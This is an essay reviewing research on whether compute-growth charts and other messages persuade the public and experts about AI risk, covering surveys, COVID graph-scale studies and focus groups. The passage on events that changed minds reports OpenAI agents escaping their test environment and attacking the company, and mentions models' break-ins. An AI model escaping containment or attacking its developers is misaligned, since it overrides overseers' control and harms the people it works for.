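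One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that argued only that AI would contribute to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, and it changed their estimates about as much as several of the real ones. Some of the changes were therefore probably noise, or an effect of answering the same question twice. An argument about speed was among the most effective, which is mildly encouraging for people who use compute charts, but each argument had only about 45 readers. AI Impacts also found that listing counterarguments under an argument reversed its effect. In an early round of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In public debate, people will usually offer counterarguments to a compute chart too.

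Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the messages about existential risk had no effect. But the ranking suggests that a campaign with limited time and money would reach more people by talking about something else.

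Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, similarly found that people were much more concerned about the harms AI causes now than about its catastrophic risks. Across their three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about existential risk fail partly because people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. They didn't test this, and none of their six themes was the speed of progress. If they are right, a compute chart that made the growth easier to grasp could help, provided that people could read it.

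### Reading the curve

During the Covid-19 pandemic, newspapers and governments printed graphs of exponential growth every day, some with linear axes and others with logarithmic ones. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans the country's death toll on one kind of axis or the other (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They asked participants in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more, repeated the question for an invented infection, and asked them to predict what total deaths would be in a week. The percentages in the table were calculated from their regression results.

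| | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer about Covid-19 deaths | 41% | 84% |
| Right answer about the invented infection | 10% | 92% |
| Accurate forecast | 30% | 41% |
| Unreasonable forecast | 64% | 53% |

A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical model, and as unreasonable if it fell outside the 99% range. For the invented infection, people with the logarithmic graph did far worse than they would have by guessing. They presumably took a flatter stretch of line to mean fewer new deaths, but on a logarithmic axis the line can flatten while weekly deaths are still rising.

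Nearly every compute chart has a logarithmic axis, so this is a problem for people who show them to the public. But the questions were about the number of deaths added, whereas a compute chart is meant to show a growth rate, which logarithmic axes display better. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic axes helped people anticipate how an epidemic would develop at growth rates of around 31%. That study is in one way closer to the AI case, because compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, like an epidemic in its early phase. A linear axis isn't a good alternative for compute, since it makes the growth seem to have begun just before the present.

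The underlying difficulty is exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it added the same amount each time. Schonger and Sele illustrate it in *Intuition and exponential growth* with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The request sounded modest because the ruler couldn't picture 63 doublings. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced training in mathematics.

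For training compute, the bias can produce very large errors. Suppose compute rose from 1 unit to 5 over the past year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 units a year will predict 25 units in five years, five times the present amount. If it instead kept growing 5× a year, it would reach 3,125 times the present amount. A chart, or a sentence stating the multiple, could correct that mistake, but it could also encourage the opposite mistake of extrapolating growth that is about to slow, as Brockman's forecast for 2023 did.

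Correcting the bias can change what people support. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Correcting such misperceptions made people more supportive of social distancing. But everyone in that study knew that a case was a sick person who could infect others. A floating-point operation does no harm in itself, so someone who learns that compute will rise 3,125-fold still needs a reason to think that this is bad.

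### Whether the graph changed opinions

Understanding a graph better does not necessarily change people's opinions. Romano and colleagues report that people shown the linear graph worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but supported the closures less strongly and expected to wear masks less often. It is hard to see why one graph would have all these effects.

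The results look even weaker without statistical adjustments. The two groups did not differ significantly in support for closures, in their preferred length, in mask wearing or in support for a tax to pay for masks, and the difference in worry was borderline. The effects on policy views appear only after adjusting for other variables, including whether people had read the graph correctly and made a good forecast. The graph had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create differences that aren't really there. The study therefore provides solid evidence about comprehension but not about policy views.

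Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 people in Canada in early April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. One group saw a linear graph of cases, another a logarithmic one, and a third no graph. The groups didn't differ in their support for staying at home or in when they expected to go back to work. Because it included a group that saw no graph, this study is the better guide to whether showing one matters at all.

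The Canadian result may not carry over to AI, because most participants had already made up their minds about staying at home. More than half rated their support for it 10 out of 10, which left little room for a graph to increase it. Participants had also seen similar graphs in the news for weeks. Fewer people have firm opinions about AI or have ever seen a compute chart.

In a 2014 study, *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, Anshul Pandey and colleagues presented evidence on subjects such as corporate tax as either charts or tables. Charts tended to be more persuasive for people without strong opinions, while tables seemed to work better on people who strongly disagreed. A compute chart might therefore influence an undecided reader more than the same numbers in a table. But the charts in that study showed evidence for the claim readers were judging, whereas a compute chart shows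 that compute has grown, and the reader is supposed to draw a conclusion about danger from that.

A chart might also persuade people just by looking scientific. In an earlier experiment, more people believed that a drug worked when the text describing it came with a simple bar chart that only repeated the text. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried to replicate this in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), with four experiments and 623 participants. The text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand the drug's effect slightly better. A compute chart contains much more information than that bar chart did, so it might have a larger effect, but its author can't rely on a scientific appearance to persuade people.

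### Explaining how the harm would happen

Climate researchers have tested whether teaching people the mechanism behind a warning persuades them. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016) that hardly any Americans could explain how global warming works. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation and keep heat from escaping. In several experiments, between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction improved both liberals' and conservatives' understanding and made them more likely to accept that climate change is real.

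In another of Ranney and Clark's experiments, seven well-chosen statistics also increased acceptance of global warming, without any explanation of the mechanism. So if compute charts fail to persuade, the lack of a mechanism may not be the reason, and adding a paragraph on how a capable system could do harm may not fix them. Numbers can persuade on their own, at least when people already know what the numbers are supposed to show. Nearly everyone has heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but far fewer people have heard an argument that connects floating-point operations to catastrophe.

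The greenhouse effect is also settled physics, with one main mechanism that can be explained in a paragraph. AI could do harm in several ways, and experts disagree about which is most serious. AI Impacts tested explanations of how AI could lead to disaster, and they barely changed people's estimates. Anyone who expects a short explanation to do for AI what it did for climate change has to account for that result. Perhaps the arguments were too abstract, or the estimates too noisy to show a real change.

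A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a compute chart, read a short account of how more capable AI could cause a particular harm, do both, or do neither. If the chart works only together with the account, concern should rise more in the group given both than in the chart-only and account-only groups combined. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 people in each, and detecting whether the chart and the account reinforce each other would take considerably more, but online surveys of that size are routine.

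### Events that changed minds

The most persuasive evidence in recent message testing was an incident. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to rate messages about AI risk as they heard them. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives didn't.

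Before the second round, details of the Hugging Face incident became public, and Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked the company. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in the first round now seemed plausible.

This fits with the AI Impacts poll, where expert opinion was the least effective argument. But the two rounds differed in other ways. The second script admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores. Engagious also found that people supported the proposed regulations, such as government testing and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those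 rules might therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Optimists' exponential claims can also fail to persuade. When Engagious tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, participants didn't believe many of its promises of exponential improvement in health, food production and the economy. Readers might also disbelieve Suleyman's essay, which uses the compute curve to predict abundance.

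Google searches show a similar response to events. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in late August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

Well-informed people also change their minds because of what AI does. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for his new forecast. Compute charts had been public for more than eight years by then. This is one person's account of his own reasoning, and it concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how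 dangerous it will be.

Two months earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. It's hard to say how much of that attention the resignation caused, because it came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack and in the same month as Anthropic's assessment of its own models' break-ins. The people who paid attention also didn't necessarily agree with him. But people can understand the signal a safety researcher sends by giving up a job, even if they don't know what a logarithm is.

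Satellite images of the ozone hole, unlike compute charts, showed the damage itself. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and the images soon showed the loss as a dark patch over the continent. People could easily understand why it mattered, because ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. The equivalent of a compute chart would have been a graph of how many tonnes of refrigerants and aerosol propellants factories were making, which would have been accurate and useful to regulators but would have alarmed few people. The images weren't the only reason for the agreement, since industry was also developing substitutes. Campaigners on AI can't simply copy this example, because much of the damage they fear hasn't happened and might leave no time to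 respond if it did.

### The case for showing the charts to experts

The best defence of compute charts is that they were never meant for the general public. Someone who already believes that more compute makes models more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous, mainly needs to know how fast compute is growing, and a chart shows this efficiently. Forecasters, regulators choosing a threshold and companies planning data centres can all use the growth rate.

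This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer people than it may seem, because many AI experts don't accept the missing steps. Before the readings in Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, while 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. The small group of safety researchers was much more inclined to accept both steps. Opinions have probably moved since then, given how much AI has improved, but machine-learning researchers still won't necessarily fill in the rest of the argument. They may also misread the chart. Romano and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even experts had trouble with logarithmic graphs.

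Experts seem to respond more than the public to evidence about AI. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel in mid-2025 and nine months later how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at 9. The average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but only 0.07 among the public. The survey doesn't show what changed their minds, and new models and test results came out during those months as compute grew.

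A chart of what AI can do is probably more convincing to sceptical experts than a chart of training compute. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that forecasts based on compute relied on a doubtful comparison with the brain and varied by decades depending on the assumptions. METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete needs fewer contestable assumptions because it measures performance directly.

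Charts can also influence the people who build AI, sometimes in ways that an author worried about risk would not want. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a post by an evaluator who contributed a task to METR's tests, compares METR's chart to Moore's law, which chip companies treated as a pace they had to match. On this view, the chart helps cause the progress it predicts, and so probably increases the risk. The same reasoning would apply to a compute chart, though the post gives no direct evidence that METR's chart has had this effect.
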